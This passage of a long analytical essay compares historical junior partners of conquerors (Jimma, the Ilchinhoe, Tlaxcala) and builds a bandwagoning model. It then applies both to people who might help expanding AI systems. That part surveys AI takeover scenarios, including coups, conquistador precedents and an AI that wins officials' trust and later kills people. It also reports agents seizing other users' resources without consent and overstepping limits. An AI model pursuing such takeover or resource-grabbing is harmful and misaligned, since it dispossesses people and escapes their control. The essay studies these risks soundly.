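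This lasted 22 years. In 1908 Jote's rivals in neighbouring provinces and his own daughter used a forged document to accuse him of secretly selling land to British Sudan, and Menelik imprisoned him. Dinka suspects that the rivals wanted Jote's trade routes and that Menelik thought Jote had become too powerful for a governor on the border. Rebellion broke out in Qellem the next year, and the new administration fell apart. The government released Jote and reinstated him in 1912, then removed him for good in 1917.

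### The Ilchinhoe

The Ilchinhoe, a political society founded in Korea in 1904, helped Japan take over the country. Its members feared Korea's aristocrats and royal officials more than they feared Japan. Suh (2016), in *New Turning Point of Ilchinhoe 一進会 Studies*, traces its early leaders to the Independence Club, a dissolved reform group, and its local members to the remnants of Tonghak, the religious movement behind the peasant rebellion of 1894. Most came from families that aristocrats and educated reformers looked down on.

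The society refused to pay various taxes to the royal household and spent the money on a school. This suited the Japanese authorities, who wanted to cut off the emperor's income. The society took a leading part in forcing Emperor Kojong from the throne in 1907, which made its members targets for the Righteous Armies. In December 1909 its leaders petitioned for union with Japan.

Historians disagree about what the members wanted. According to a summary by Stanford University's history department, Yumi Moon argues in *Populist Collaborators* (2013) that they would give up the monarchy's sovereignty if this brought ordinary people rights and equality. Suh, who reviewed the book, thinks the leaders mostly wanted power for themselves. She cites members who took up tenants' complaints against estate supervisors and then took the supervisors' jobs. Moon's explanation fits the early tax protests,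 but it fits the petition less well, because many provincial members left the society over it.

Japan never made the society a binding promise. One of its leaders, Yi Yong-gu, supported Tarui Tokichi's plan for a federation and expected Japan to lead it. But according to Akarinohon's *Japan–Korea Annexation Treaty*, the Japanese cabinet had already decided on 6 July 1909 to annex Korea and only needed a justification that other governments would accept. The cabinet began arranging a petition through Sugiyama Shigemaru, an adviser to the Ilchinhoe. Because the society was asking for something Japan had already decided to do, it could hardly demand anything in return.

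A few Ilchinhoe leaders did well. Song Pyong-jun held a senior government post before the annexation and later received a Japanese title. But Japan also gave a title to Yi Wan-yong, the aristocratic prime minister whose power the society had hoped to break by bringing Japan in. The Japanese authorities dissolved the society on 26 September 1910, about a month after the annexation. They had disliked its attempts to control local taxation and no longer needed its support.

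### Tlaxcala

Tlaxcala was one of the few states in central Mexico that the Mexica, often called the Aztecs, had not conquered. The Mexica had fought it for generations and controlled much of the land around it. Tlaxcala fought Hernán Cortés when he arrived in 1519, then joined him against the Mexica.

*Indian Conquistadors* (Matthew and Oudijk, 2007), a collection of studies of Spain's local allies, shows how much the Spaniards depended on them. The Tlaxcalan ruler Xicotencatl insisted on sending 10,000 soldiers with Cortés to the city of Cholula. At least 24,000 allies from Tlaxcala and elsewhere fought beside about 500 Spaniards at the siege of Tenochtitlan, the Mexica capital. Allied peoples also supplied food, porters and guides. In a letter of 1567, Tlaxcala claimed to have provided 20,000 soldiers for Spanish conquests. It had reason to exaggerate, but Spanish writers often left the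 allies out altogether.

The Tlaxcalans later said that Cortés had promised them freedom from tribute, part of the conquered land and an equal share of the spoils. Spanish records contain little evidence of these promises, and historians don't know whether he made all of them. Tlaxcala began to press for the tribute exemption in the 1560s, about forty years after the war.

The Spanish crown did give Tlaxcala some privileges. The city received the title of "very noble and loyal city" and kept its own form of government. Some nobles could carry weapons and wear Spanish clothes. The crown also limited the tribute Tlaxcala sent to Mexico City and the labour it owed in nearby Puebla. But both were still a heavy burden, and Spaniards kept settling on Tlaxcalan land. The Tlaxcalans went to court to remove them and usually lost. In 1584 the historian Diego Muñoz Camargo travelled to Spain to give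 the king an account of Tlaxcala's services.

Other allies also had to ask for their rewards. The ruler of Tepexi, in what is now Puebla state, was said to have conquered as many as twenty towns for Spain. In 1584 his grandson brought about thirty witnesses to support a claim for exemption from tribute, and he won it in 1588.

Tlaxcala got its best terms when Spain needed it again. In 1560 the viceroy asked for settlers to help secure the northern frontier. Tlaxcala's council agreed, then refused. By 1590, when another viceroy asked, life in Tlaxcala had become much harder, and about 1,500 men, women and children went. The terms gave them and their descendants the status of minor nobles and exempted them from tribute and forced labour. They could ride horses and carry weapons, and they would live apart from Spaniards. Two of Tlaxcala's rulers opposed the plan and sued the government. Enemies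 killed sixty settlers soon after they arrived.

Tlaxcalans and other allies who settled elsewhere also kept some advantages. In *Memories of Conquest*, Matthew (2012) finds that the Spanish in Guatemala ruled the descendants of allied warriors as Indians but gave them privileges that their Maya neighbours lacked. A community with Tlaxcalan roots at Analco, in Oaxaca, defended its privileges in court for centuries. Its people worked for the Spanish as interpreters and spies, which made them unpopular with the local Zapotecs.

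Many of the people who marched with the Spanish were forced to join and were not partners. Nuño de Guzmán conscripted local men for his campaign in western Mexico in 1530–31 and treated them brutally, and some conscripts went to war in chains. The communities that won privileges also left the most petitions and lawsuits, so their records probably make the alliance look better than it was for most of those who fought.

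### How long the gains lasted

Jimma and Tlaxcala did best as communities. Both kept their own governments, which could provide soldiers or taxes every year and so could threaten to stop. Tlaxcala's council did refuse a viceroy in 1560. The Ilchinhoe is the clearest case of a partner that lost its place when the conqueror no longer needed it. It had no territory, and it had little left to withhold once it had helped bring down Kojong and signed its petition.

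Jimma is more complicated, because it was still paying a very large tribute four years before Abba Jifar's death. Haile Selassie needed the money as much as Menelik had, but he no longer needed a king to collect it. In 1933 he sent Qellem its first salaried governor so that he could control the province's revenue directly. Being useful therefore protects a partner only while the conqueror cannot get the same service another way.

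Jote's fall fits the pattern less well. He seems to have lost his province in 1908 because he was too strong, while his trade and local authority were still valuable. His return in 1912 fits better, since the government had tried to rule without him and failed. The qualities that made him useful also made him look dangerous, and Menelik may have suspected Abba Jifar for a similar reason.

Tona is a different kind of exception. He became governor even though he had not helped Menelik before the war, probably because Menelik needed somebody the people of Wolayta would obey. A ruler could sometimes make himself useful after losing, but too late to spare his people the war.

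Tlaxcala and its colonies kept some privileges long after the wars that had earned them, and the courts help to explain why. The Spanish king saw Cortés and other powerful settlers as possible threats to his authority, so he had reason to hear complaints against them. The peasants who sued in Qellem had no outside authority to turn to, because their judge was the governor himself.

Abba Jifar had no court to appeal to either, and the wars he joined had left him with fewer possible allies. After Kaffa fell in 1897, Jimma had no independent neighbour that could help it resist the emperor.

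## When joining in makes the weaker party safer: a worked model

This example shows when a weaker state becomes safer by helping a stronger one to conquer, as Abba Jifar helped Menelik. State A has a strength of 5, B has 4 and C has 3, where strength combines soldiers, weapons and money. A state or an alliance can hold off an attacker if it is at least as strong as the attacker, and a conqueror adds the conquered state's strength to its own. B fears A and must decide what to do about C.

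### Balancing and bandwagoning for profit

B could balance, which means joining other weak parties against the strongest one, or it could bandwagon, which means joining A. Kenneth Waltz, whose 1979 book made the term "bandwagoning" familiar, argued that lesser states choose the weaker side when they can, because the stronger side is the one that threatens them. Walt (1988), in *Testing theories of alliance formation*, objected that counting strength alone gives wrong predictions. In his theory, states usually balance against the most threatening state, and how threatening a state is depends on its strength, how near it is, how well it can attack and how aggressive it seems.

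Schweller (1994), in *Bandwagoning for Profit*, replied that Walt had looked only at states under threat. Many others join the stronger side because they want a share of what it takes. Schweller compared them to jackals following a lion. In his view, states balance to avoid losses and usually bandwagon to gain something.

The spoils might also make the weaker party safer. Schweller cites the historian Roy Douglas, who wrote of Stalin's dealings with Hitler that scraps from the lion's kill gave lesser beasts the strength to resist the lion later. Whether the weaker party gains enough strength to resist its partner depends on how the two divide the spoils.

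### How much of C would make B safe

If B allies with C, they have 7 against A's 5 and can hold it off. If B stands aside while A conquers C, A has 8 against B's 4, which is the worst result for B. If B helps A and receives a share *s* of C's strength, B ends up with 4 + 3*s* and A with 5 + 3(1 − *s*). B matches A only if

4 + 3*s* ≥ 5 + 3(1 − *s*), which means *s* ≥ 2/3.

An equal split of C is not enough, since it leaves B with 5.5 against A's 6.5. To close the gap it started with, B needs twice as much of C as A gets.

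Weaker partners seldom get such terms. Schweller quotes the historian Garrett Mattingly on the partitions of Renaissance Italy, in which "the biggest dog gets the meatiest bone". If A and B divided C in proportion to their size, B would get four-ninths of it and end up with about 5.3 to A's 6.7. B would still be four-fifths as strong as A, but it could no longer call on C for help.

Venice made this kind of bargain in the Italian Wars, when it went over to the French side in return for a promise of half of Lombardy. Machiavelli thought the Venetians had made the French king master of two-thirds of Italy to gain a few cities. Schweller recounts that in 1508 France joined Spain and Austria in a league to divide Venice's territory.

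B could also conquer C by itself, which would give it 7, but only if A stays out, because A and C together have 8. A has a good reason to interfere, since it would otherwise fall from first place to second. B might therefore offer A compensation. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) explains compensation as a way for a growing state to give its rivals less reason to attack it. B can give A up to a third of C without becoming weaker than A, and at that limit each has 6. The division is the same when a junior partner receives only its minimum share.

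### Alliance or conquest

An alliance with C and the conquest of C both give B's side a strength of 7. Conquest therefore makes B no safer than a reliable alliance would, and it takes away the independence of C's people. B has a case for conquest only if its losses in the war would be small enough and it either cannot trust C or could use C's strength better by controlling it.

C might stay out when A attacks B, hoping that A will wear itself out. Schweller calls this distancing and compares it to the Cyclops's favour to Odysseus, which was to eat him last. Staying out would be short-sighted, because once A had taken B, it would have 9 against C's 3. But B cannot be sure that C's rulers will see this in time.

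A conquered C cannot easily change sides, though its people may resist, and B would have to keep soldiers there. B needs only 1 of C's 3 units to match A's 5, so conquest can work even if B can use only a third of C's strength, provided that B loses nothing in the fighting. An alliance can also work if C sends only a third of its strength. If B could use all of C's strength, it could lose up to 2 units conquering C and still match A, as long as A did not attack before that war was over.

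Alliances also have running costs, because B and C would have to stay armed as long as A was dangerous. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that a state may prefer one war to the expense of deterring an enemy forever. He quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the cost of permanently deterring the Soviet Union could drive the United States to war or to some kind of dictatorship. For the same reason, B and C might attack A while they still had the advantage.

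### The commitment problem

A commitment problem is the difficulty of trusting a promise that the stronger side will later have no reason to keep. Fearon illustrates it with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to keep an agreement to live in peace, and the threat of revenge doesn't help because the victim would be dead.

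A has a strong reason to promise B two-thirds of C, since B's help changes the odds from 5 against 7 to 9 against 3. Once C has fallen, A no longer needs B. If A's troops hold more than a third of C by then, A is stronger than B and can keep what it holds. B would be safer if its own soldiers occupied its share during the war. The Ilchinhoe had neither such soldiers nor a promise.

In Fearon's account, the bargain fails because the balance of strength changes and gives one side a reason to break it. This can happen even if A is neither dishonest nor greedy and the two sides understand each other's motives perfectly.

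Attacking a partner can still be a mistake. Napoleon and Hitler both attacked their partners, and Schweller argues that this created the coalitions that destroyed them. A conqueror with other strong enemies has a reason to keep its partners content. In the example, A has no such reason, because its only remaining enemy is B.

Powell adds that agreements are especially fragile when the parties are dividing something that is itself a source of power, as Israel and its neighbours were over the Golan Heights. Whoever gives up ground today is less able to refuse the next demand. But Fearon showed in a later model that this need not lead to war. If each concession changes the balance only slightly, the weaker side keeps giving way. Powell finds that war becomes likely when a single concession, such as a mountain pass, changes the balance sharply. If a war would destroy a tenth of what is at stake,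 the concession has to raise the other side's chance of winning by about 11 percentage points for war to become likely. If A is patient, it might therefore get most of what it wants from B without attacking.

### A stronger A and a growing A

The table lists A's strength first, then the strength of B's side. In the last column, A starts at 5, and its own strength doubles after C's fate is settled.

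| B's choice | A starts at 5 | A starts at 8 | A grows from 5 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ally with C | 5 against 7 | 8 against 7 | 10 against 7 |
| Stand aside while A takes C | 8 against 4 | 11 against 4 | 13 against 4 |
| Help A for half of C | 6.5 against 5.5 | 9.5 against 5.5 | 11.5 against 5.5 |
| Help A for two-thirds of C | 6 against 6 | 9 against 6 | 11 against 6 |
| Take C alone | 5 against 7 | 8 against 7 | 10 against 7 |

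When A starts at 8, no share of C makes a junior partner safe, because even with all of C, B is one unit weaker than A. Balancing fails by the same margin. B can survive only if defending is easier than attacking, as it was for Ethiopia in its mountains in 1896. If each defending unit is worth at least 8/7 (about 1.14) attacking units, 7 can hold off 8. A junior partner with two-thirds of C is safe only if this advantage reaches 1.5, and B can hold out with only its own 4 units only if it reaches 2.

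Growth is harder to guard against, because B can do everything right and still lose its safety later. If B takes all of C, it leads A by 7 to 5, and A overtakes it only by growing more than 40 per cent. If B is a junior partner and gets two-thirds of C, it has no margin and falls behind as soon as A grows. If B expects A's own strength to rise by 20 per cent, it needs at least five-sixths of C to keep level.

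B might do better to attack A before it grows. Powell gives a condition for this. Let *d* be the fraction of what is at stake that a war would destroy, and let Δ be the rise in A's chance of winning. A state that cares enough about the future prefers to fight now if

Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*.

Assume that each side's chance of winning equals its share of their combined strength. Against B's 7, A's chance is 5/12 (42 per cent) now and 10/17 (59 per cent) later. B should attack at once if the war would destroy less than about 15 per cent of what is at stake. If it would destroy 20 per cent, B does better to keep the peace and give in to A's later demands.

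Fearon points out that a state in B's position may attack even if it doesn't expect an invasion, because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. Before 1914, German and Austrian leaders feared what a stronger Russia would do in the Balkans. Russia could have promised restraint, but Fearon thinks the promise would have been too obviously unenforceable to be worth making. The same argument would apply to an AI system that kept improving, and *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies it to states racing to build one.

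### Why two parties might leave the third alone

B may have a reason to refuse A's offer even if C means nothing to it. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2006), in *Coalition Formation in Political Games*, studied which groups can hold power together when nobody can trust anybody's promises. They published the work in 2008 as *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies*. They had rulers within one country in mind, such as the members of a military junta, but the reasoning carries over to states. The model assumes that:

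- Each member has a fixed amount of power, which everybody knows.
- A group can remove the others if it has more than half of the total power of those who remain, or more than some higher fraction.
- Members want above all to stay in the ruling group. Beyond that, they prefer a group with less total power, because the members share the benefits according to their power.
- Removed members never return, and their power disappears with them.
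- Nobody can make a binding promise not to turn on a partner later.

The proof starts with the smallest groups. A single ruler is stable, because nobody is left to remove him. Two members of unequal power are not stable, because the stronger has more than half of the power and can remove the weaker. Now take three members with power 3, 4 and 5. Any two could remove the third, but the stronger of the two would then remove the weaker, so the weaker refuses to join. No member has more than half of the total of 12, so all three stay. The same rule applies to larger groups, which are stable if they contain no smaller stable group strong enough to take over.

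The strongest member in this model is not necessarily safe. If a fourth member with a power of 10 joins, the original three hold 12 of the total 22, so they can remove the newcomer. They can do this safely because the three of them are stable on their own. The partition of Poland has a similar structure, although Poland was the weakest of the four states. Three powers divided it, and probably none of them was strong enough to overcome the other two.

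Acemoglu and his co-authors conclude that juntas of three should be more common than juntas of two. The economist Gordon Tullock, whom Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin quote in a later paper, expected juntas to keep losing members until one man was left. The two views differ on how far ahead the members look. Roman history has examples that fit each view. Caesar and Pompey were at war four years after the death of Crassus, their third partner. But in 36 BC Octavian pushed Lepidus out of a later alliance of three, and within five years he had defeated Antony, his last partner.

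Unlike a removed junta member's strength, a conquered country's strength does not vanish, but one conqueror is still almost always in danger from the other. A can remove B afterwards if B gets less than two-thirds of C, and B can remove A if B gets more. Both are safe only if B gets exactly two-thirds, and conquerors could not measure a country that precisely.

The result fails once one party has more than half of the total. With 8 out of 15, A can remove both B and C, whatever they agree between themselves. In the growth example, A reaches this point when it passes 7, the combined strength of the other two. Until then, C's survival is B's best protection.

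Stronger defences can make C less safe. Suppose a group needs more than two-thirds of the total power to remove the rest. A could not remove B after C had gone, because A would have only 5 of the remaining 9 units of power. But A and B together have 9 of the original 12, which is enough to remove C. B can now join A safely, and C loses the protection it had when its neighbours feared each other.

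### Distance, misjudged strength, honour and law

These models don't account for strength declining with distance. If A could bring only two-thirds of its 8 units to B's border, it would have 5.3 there, and B and C could stop it. A distant power may even make a good ally, as Britain did for Japan in 1902.

Rulers also misjudge strength. Just before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, and most European observers agreed. The Japanese chief of staff gave his own side a 50 percent chance of winning if it attacked immediately. According to Fearon, Japan did not correct Russia's mistake because the Russians would not have believed a boast, and a detailed explanation would have given away the plan. In the example, a small error is enough to ruin B, because an alliance with C works if A's strength is 7 but fails if it is 8.

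Some rulers keep their word or fight even when they would probably do better not to. Bavaria stayed with Louis XIV when his smaller allies deserted him in 1702 and 1703. King Tona of Wolayta twice refused to pay tribute to a much larger empire. Honour may explain such choices, but they can also be calculated. Fearon suggests that a small nation may fight a war it expects to lose in order to gain a reputation for being hard to subdue, and mentions Finland and the Chechens.

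Law can make a promise worth more if someone can enforce it. Powell compares the problem to a contract dispute in which arbitration would save both sides money, but only if the loser cannot ignore the ruling. Unlike Abba Jifar, Tlaxcala had courts to turn to.

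## Whether people would side with expanding AI systems

In the worked example, A could be an AI system instead of a state, and B could be a government, a company or a group of people deciding whether to help it. People could also use AI systems that they fully control to take from others, as Menelik used rifles. If the AI systems were expanding for their own ends, the people who helped them would be junior partners, as Abba Jifar was. People could enter either arrangement because they feared ending up among the losers. Neither has happened on anything like the scale of the nineteenth-century conquests, so most writing about them is forecast or analogy, though a few experiments bear on parts of the question.

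### People who use AI to take from others

Menelik needed a great many people to conquer the south. Farmers had to join his campaigns and governors had to stay loyal, and any of them might have refused. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove this check on a leader, who could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems. They are most worried about three situations:

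- A head of state builds an army and civil service of AI systems that obey him personally.
- A developer hides a loyalty to himself in systems that the government later adopts.
- A few people in a company or government are the only ones who can use the most capable systems, and use them to plan a seizure of power.

History supports the premise that coups need cooperation. The Soviet coup of August 1991 failed partly because commanders would not attack the Russian parliament building. The claim that AI systems could do the work of those commanders is a forecast.

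In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect a state that is about to fall hopelessly behind in AI to sabotage the leader's projects, first with cyberattacks and then, if those fail, by bombing data centres. In *Modelling the Geopolitics of AI Development* (2025), Amadori and colleagues consider countries too weak to do this. Such a country would depend on a superpower winning the race without a major war, keeping control of its own AI, and then choosing to respect its smaller allies. Those allies would face the commitment problem, because the superpower could not credibly promise that respect in advance.

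The fear in these accounts is close to Japan's, because an AI system about to start improving itself could look like a deadline, as the Trans-Siberian Railway did to Japanese leaders. Japan responded by taking land from a weaker neighbour, but that helps only if the neighbour has something that closes the gap, as Menelik's neighbours had ivory he could trade for rifles. The most advanced AI depends on data centres, electricity and chips from a handful of factories, and most weak countries have little of these to take. Taiwan is the main exception, because it makes most of the world's most advanced chips. A state might want to control Taiwan or keep its factories from a rival, much as Japan wanted to keep Russian warships out of Korean harbours. Fear of falling behind could therefore give states Japan's motive, but they would be more likely to target rivals' data centres and the chip supply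 than weak neighbours in general. Weak neighbours would be in more danger from a state that already had far better military AI, as the Arsi were from Shewa's rifles.

A person who uses AI to seize power may also end up working for the AI. One commenter in the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argued that anyone who attempted such a coup would make it very easy for misaligned systems, whose goals differ from what their makers intended, to take power. Unlike Menelik, who did not have to trust his rifles, the plotter would have to trust the AI to carry out the coup, and could not easily use people to control it.

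### Kokotajlo's conquistadors

In 2020 Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for the research group AI Impacts, published an essay called *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*. He was answering people who thought that an AI system would need more power than the rest of the world combined before it could take over. His counterexamples were three small forces:

- Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and controlled the Mexica capital two years later.
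- Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, in the middle of a civil war, and captured the emperor at their first meeting.
- Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, had seized key ports around the Indian Ocean by 1513.

Kokotajlo thought that better weapons explained only part of this. The invaders also had more experience of conquest than the people they met. They knew which promises they could break, and they used local conflicts to find allies. He suggested imagining an AI takeover less as humans against robots and more as humans against other humans with AI advisers. The side with the advisers would win, and by the end the advisers would somehow have become the real rulers. Their human allies might not know that they were the junior partners.

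Several readers objected that Kokotajlo had left out disease, since smallpox and other illnesses devastated the Americas. He replied that disease had not helped Albuquerque at all. In Mexico, he wrote, smallpox arrived only after Cortés had killed the emperor and fled the capital, and it also struck Cortés's allies. He added that even a society that had lost nine-tenths of its people would have vastly outnumbered the Spaniards. A critic answered that a society with such losses can hardly organise itself, so counting the survivors exaggerates its strength.

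Disease probably mattered more than the essay allowed, partly because it created the divisions that the Spaniards used. Smallpox killed the next Mexica ruler within months of his taking power. The Inca civil war began after an emperor died, probably in an epidemic. Kokotajlo suspected that disease helped the Spaniards mainly by causing chaos. He later read several histories and decided that his original argument held. If he is right about the chaos, the precedent applies best to an AI system that appears during a war, an epidemic or a political collapse.

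Other readers thought he had underrated horses, ships and steel. One commenter contrasted the three cases with Japan in the 1850s, which also faced much better technology but had leaders as skilled at strategy and diplomacy as the Westerners.

The phrase "small force" is also misleading. Kokotajlo estimates that 80,000 to 200,000 local warriors joined about 1,000 Spaniards in the last assault on the Mexica capital. Even at the lower figure of 24,000, allies would have made up nearly the whole army. The precedent therefore depends on many people choosing to help, and Tlaxcala helped because the Mexica were already its enemy. As an analogy, it shows that a small newcomer can win this way, but not how often one would.

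In 2025 Kokotajlo and several co-authors published *AI 2027*, a detailed forecast with two endings. In the worse one, China is close behind, so American officials keep using an AI system they have reason to distrust. The system gives good advice, gains their confidence, and builds factories and robots with their approval until it no longer needs people, and then kills them. The officials think AI is their weapon against China, and their fear of falling behind leads them to help a system that is expanding for itself.

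### Helping without choosing a side

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could lose control to AI without being conquered. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people's work, taxes and support. Companies that replace workers with cheaper AI will outcompete those that do not, and governments face similar pressure. As AI takes over more of the work, institutions need people less and have less reason to serve them. The changes also reinforce each other, because those who gain economic power can use it to change the law. In this account, people help AI expand through ordinary decisions about what to buy and whom to employ, without having to like AI or betray anyone.

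Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such accounts leave out conflict and treat people as onlookers. He expects two blocs to form. The "AI-loyalists" would be company owners, along with workers and suppliers whose income depended on AI. Their opponents would be people who had lost their jobs or independence to it. He also expects some people to become attached to AI systems that provide care and company, and others to react against them.

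His evidence is mostly historical, such as the English textile workers who broke machines in 1811–12, and he presents these cases as aids to thought, not predictions. They show that people resist new technology, but the machine-breakers lost, so their case is weak evidence that resistance would stop AI. A better parallel for his loyalists is the Japanese traders and settlers whose need for protection helped draw Japan into Korea.

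People might also help an AI system simply because it paid them. RentAHuman, a website that appeared in 2026, drew attention for letting AI agents hire people. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 779 tasks advertised there and on a similar site on 31 May 2026. Nearly half required somebody to do something in the physical world. Only 72 listings were labelled as coming from an agent or bot, while 676 were labelled as coming from a human. Users or the sites supplied these labels, and the 72 listings came from just 20 displayed names. The audit covered only advertisements, so it doesn't show who accepted the work or whether they cared who was paying. It does show that a market for such errands exists, though people seem to be the main customers.

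### People who say they would welcome AI rule

A few people openly want AI to replace humanity. *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (Torres, 2026) quotes the news site Vox, which defines successionists as people who regard AI as humanity's rightful heir and would hand over the world to it even if that meant human extinction. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* excerpts a *Wall Street Journal* essay that names the Google co-founder Larry Page and the AI researcher Richard Sutton among those untroubled by the prospect. The essay calls this "a niche position in the AI world". *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reproduces an October 2026 post in which Elon Musk wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for "a biological bootloader". Many readers took him to mean that machines should replace people.

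According to Gizmodo, a British government paper written for the 2023 AI safety summit described a scenario in which "AI sympathizers" deliberately set an AI system free.

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), Jan Kulveit argues that such views spread partly because they relieve a painful conflict that people who build AI feel between their work and its dangers. Builders who accept successionism can see themselves as heroes and expect a good outcome. He thinks it also appeals to the wish to be on the winning side of something that looks inevitable. That last motive is close to bandwagoning, but the essay supports its claims with quotations rather than measurements. One critic replied that Kulveit was explaining his opponents' psychology before answering their arguments, and that somebody could write much the same essay about people who worry about AI.

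A successionist who accepts extinction is not a junior partner in the sense used for Jimma, because he isn't looking for safety or a share. Torres argues that many people in Silicon Valley instead want to become the new beings themselves, by merging with machines or uploading their minds. They would expect to be among the winners, so they are more like Menelik than his allies.

Three weeks after moving to San Francisco, Teslo (2026) wrote in *Handing over humanity* that few people there wanted humanity to disappear, but many saw "handover", in which people survive and a benevolent AI decides their future, as one of the better outcomes. A man who was building AI at a large company told her he did not prefer this but saw no alternative, and that it was much better than everyone dying. A ruler who accepted a protectorate could have reasoned the same way. Teslo was reporting conversations in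 a small and unusual group. She also asked where everyone else's consent came in, which is a fair question because the people making the handover would be giving away other people's power along with their own.

Some people might prefer AI to particular human rulers. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* argues that current AI models are kinder, more patient and more honest than people, so future systems may live up to human moral standards better than a randomly selected person would. It adds that training might make those future systems less kind. In another online debate, a participant wrote that if aliens were oppressing him and building AI, he would probably side with the AI in the hope of getting something in return. The members of the Ilchinhoe sided with Japan for a similar reason. People who already feel mistreated by their governments may have the strongest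 reasons to side with AI systems.

### Experiments and surveys

The closest experiment on choosing sides resembles the three-party model. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) put 2,234 people into groups of three to divide 12 points over ten rounds. Any two players could agree on a division and leave the third with nothing. Each player saw the other two labelled as Human or AI, but all the players were people.

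Players with the Human label preferred each other. When they faced one Human and one AI opponent and made a two-player deal, they chose the Human 63 per cent of the time. In mixed groups, players with the AI label joined 83.5 per cent of the final agreements, compared with 88.2 per cent for the others, and earned about 18 per cent less. Most of the earnings gap came from worse terms in the agreements they joined. The results were similar whether the instructions described the AI as independent or as acting for a person.

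People favoured other humans, but not very strongly. More than a third of those two-player deals were with a supposed AI against a fellow human. The people who made them kept slightly more points on average, though the difference could be chance.

*Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) found no such leaning. In each group, three people and one programmed player, labelled either AI or human, each decided how much to contribute to a common fund. The group's behaviour predicted cooperation, but the label did not. Players saw only anonymous group totals, so they could not single out the AI for worse treatment. Labels may matter more when people have to pick a partner. The AI player had no power to threaten anybody in either experiment, whereas Abba Jifar submitted to Menelik because Menelik had that power.

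Surveys have mostly asked about broader attitudes. The Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, a survey by a group that campaigns for such rules, found that two-thirds of American adults thought advanced AI without proper safeguards was likely to do significant harm to humanity. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that 59 per cent of respondents worldwide thought in 2025 that AI products brought more benefits than drawbacks, up from 55 per cent a year earlier. Neither question asked whether people would help an AI system against other people. Fear of AI would not necessarily stop them from doing so, since fear made Maria Theresa join a partition she detested.

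### When every user has a separate agent

People may also take from each other through AI agents without deciding to. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared groups in which one AI agent served every user with groups in which each user had their own. They used five AI models and 77 scenarios in four settings: researchers sharing a computing budget, patients seeking urgent appointments at a full clinic, friends placing a joint order or booking, and programmers trying to add their changes before a deadline. In every scenario, it was impossible to give all the users everything they wanted.

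Separate agents did worse than a single agent in all four settings, even when they could send each other messages. With the shared computing budget, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30 per cent of the best possible result, against 64 per cent for a single agent. Without messages, the teams achieved 7 per cent. In larger teams, many agents never acted. In the joint orders and bookings, a single agent honoured one user's special request about twice as often as a team did, partly because team members completed the purchase before reading their messages.

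GPT and Qwen agents took resources from other users by stopping or shrinking their computing jobs without consent, on average between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Claude Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per run on average, and Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually had better overall results than runs of the same scenario without it, so the agents may often have been stopping less important work.

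This evidence is only indirect. The agents worked for their users and had no territory or plans of their own, and nobody in the experiment had to choose between people and AI. The results are better evidence about people who use AI than about people who help it, because they show that one user's agent can take from another user without either user intending it. They also give groups a reason to put one AI system in charge of what they share, the kind of step *Gradual Disempowerment* warns about. But Paliskara and colleagues found other remedies. In the clinic, clearer instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent, above the single agent's 84.3.

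### Reasons to doubt that people would take the AI's side

Few people today have reason to see AI as a separate side. They use products from competing companies, and an AI system that tried to seize power would face other AI systems working for its intended victims. The three-party model treats A as a single actor. If AI systems were as divided as the European powers were, people could play them against each other, at least until the systems reached an agreement.

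AI systems also might not try to dispossess anyone. *What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do?* draws on evolutionary biology and game theory to argue that even a misaligned system would probably cooperate with people or avoid them, because powerful parties often reach arrangements short of conquest. This argument is also an analogy, and it depends on both sides being powerful. In the worked model, the restraint disappears once one party has more than half the total strength.

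There is some evidence that AI agents will take things nobody gave them. Paliskara and colleagues cite two cases from 2026, an incident at the AI company Hugging Face and a group of agents that took over a public wiki. The agents were trying to solve a security task, so the cases are evidence of agents overstepping limits to achieve an assigned goal, which is very different from building an empire.

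People who sided with an AI system could also face legal penalties that Abba Jifar did not. Anyone who helped it steal money or break into a data centre would be committing an ordinary crime and could go to prison. Most people also feel some loyalty to their families and countries, and perhaps to humanity. The bargaining experiment is mild evidence of loyalty to humanity. But Gobana Dacche conquered other Oromo for Menelik, and he may never have thought of them as his own side. Loyalty to humanity could be just as weak among people who had more immediate enemies.

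Laws would restrain private helpers more than governments. One participant in a discussion of AI risk imagined an AI system that escaped from its developer's servers and allied with North Korea. Such a government could offer electricity, buildings and protection from foreign police, and it already fears its enemies. This is only a thought experiment, but an AI system seeking such a partner would not need to win over the public.

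## Whether siding with AI systems would protect anyone

Jimma kept its king while Menelik needed its tribute, and Japan dissolved the Ilchinhoe once it no longer needed the society. People who helped an expanding AI system dispossess others would similarly be fairly safe while the system needed them, but after that they would depend on its promises.

### What AI systems might need from people

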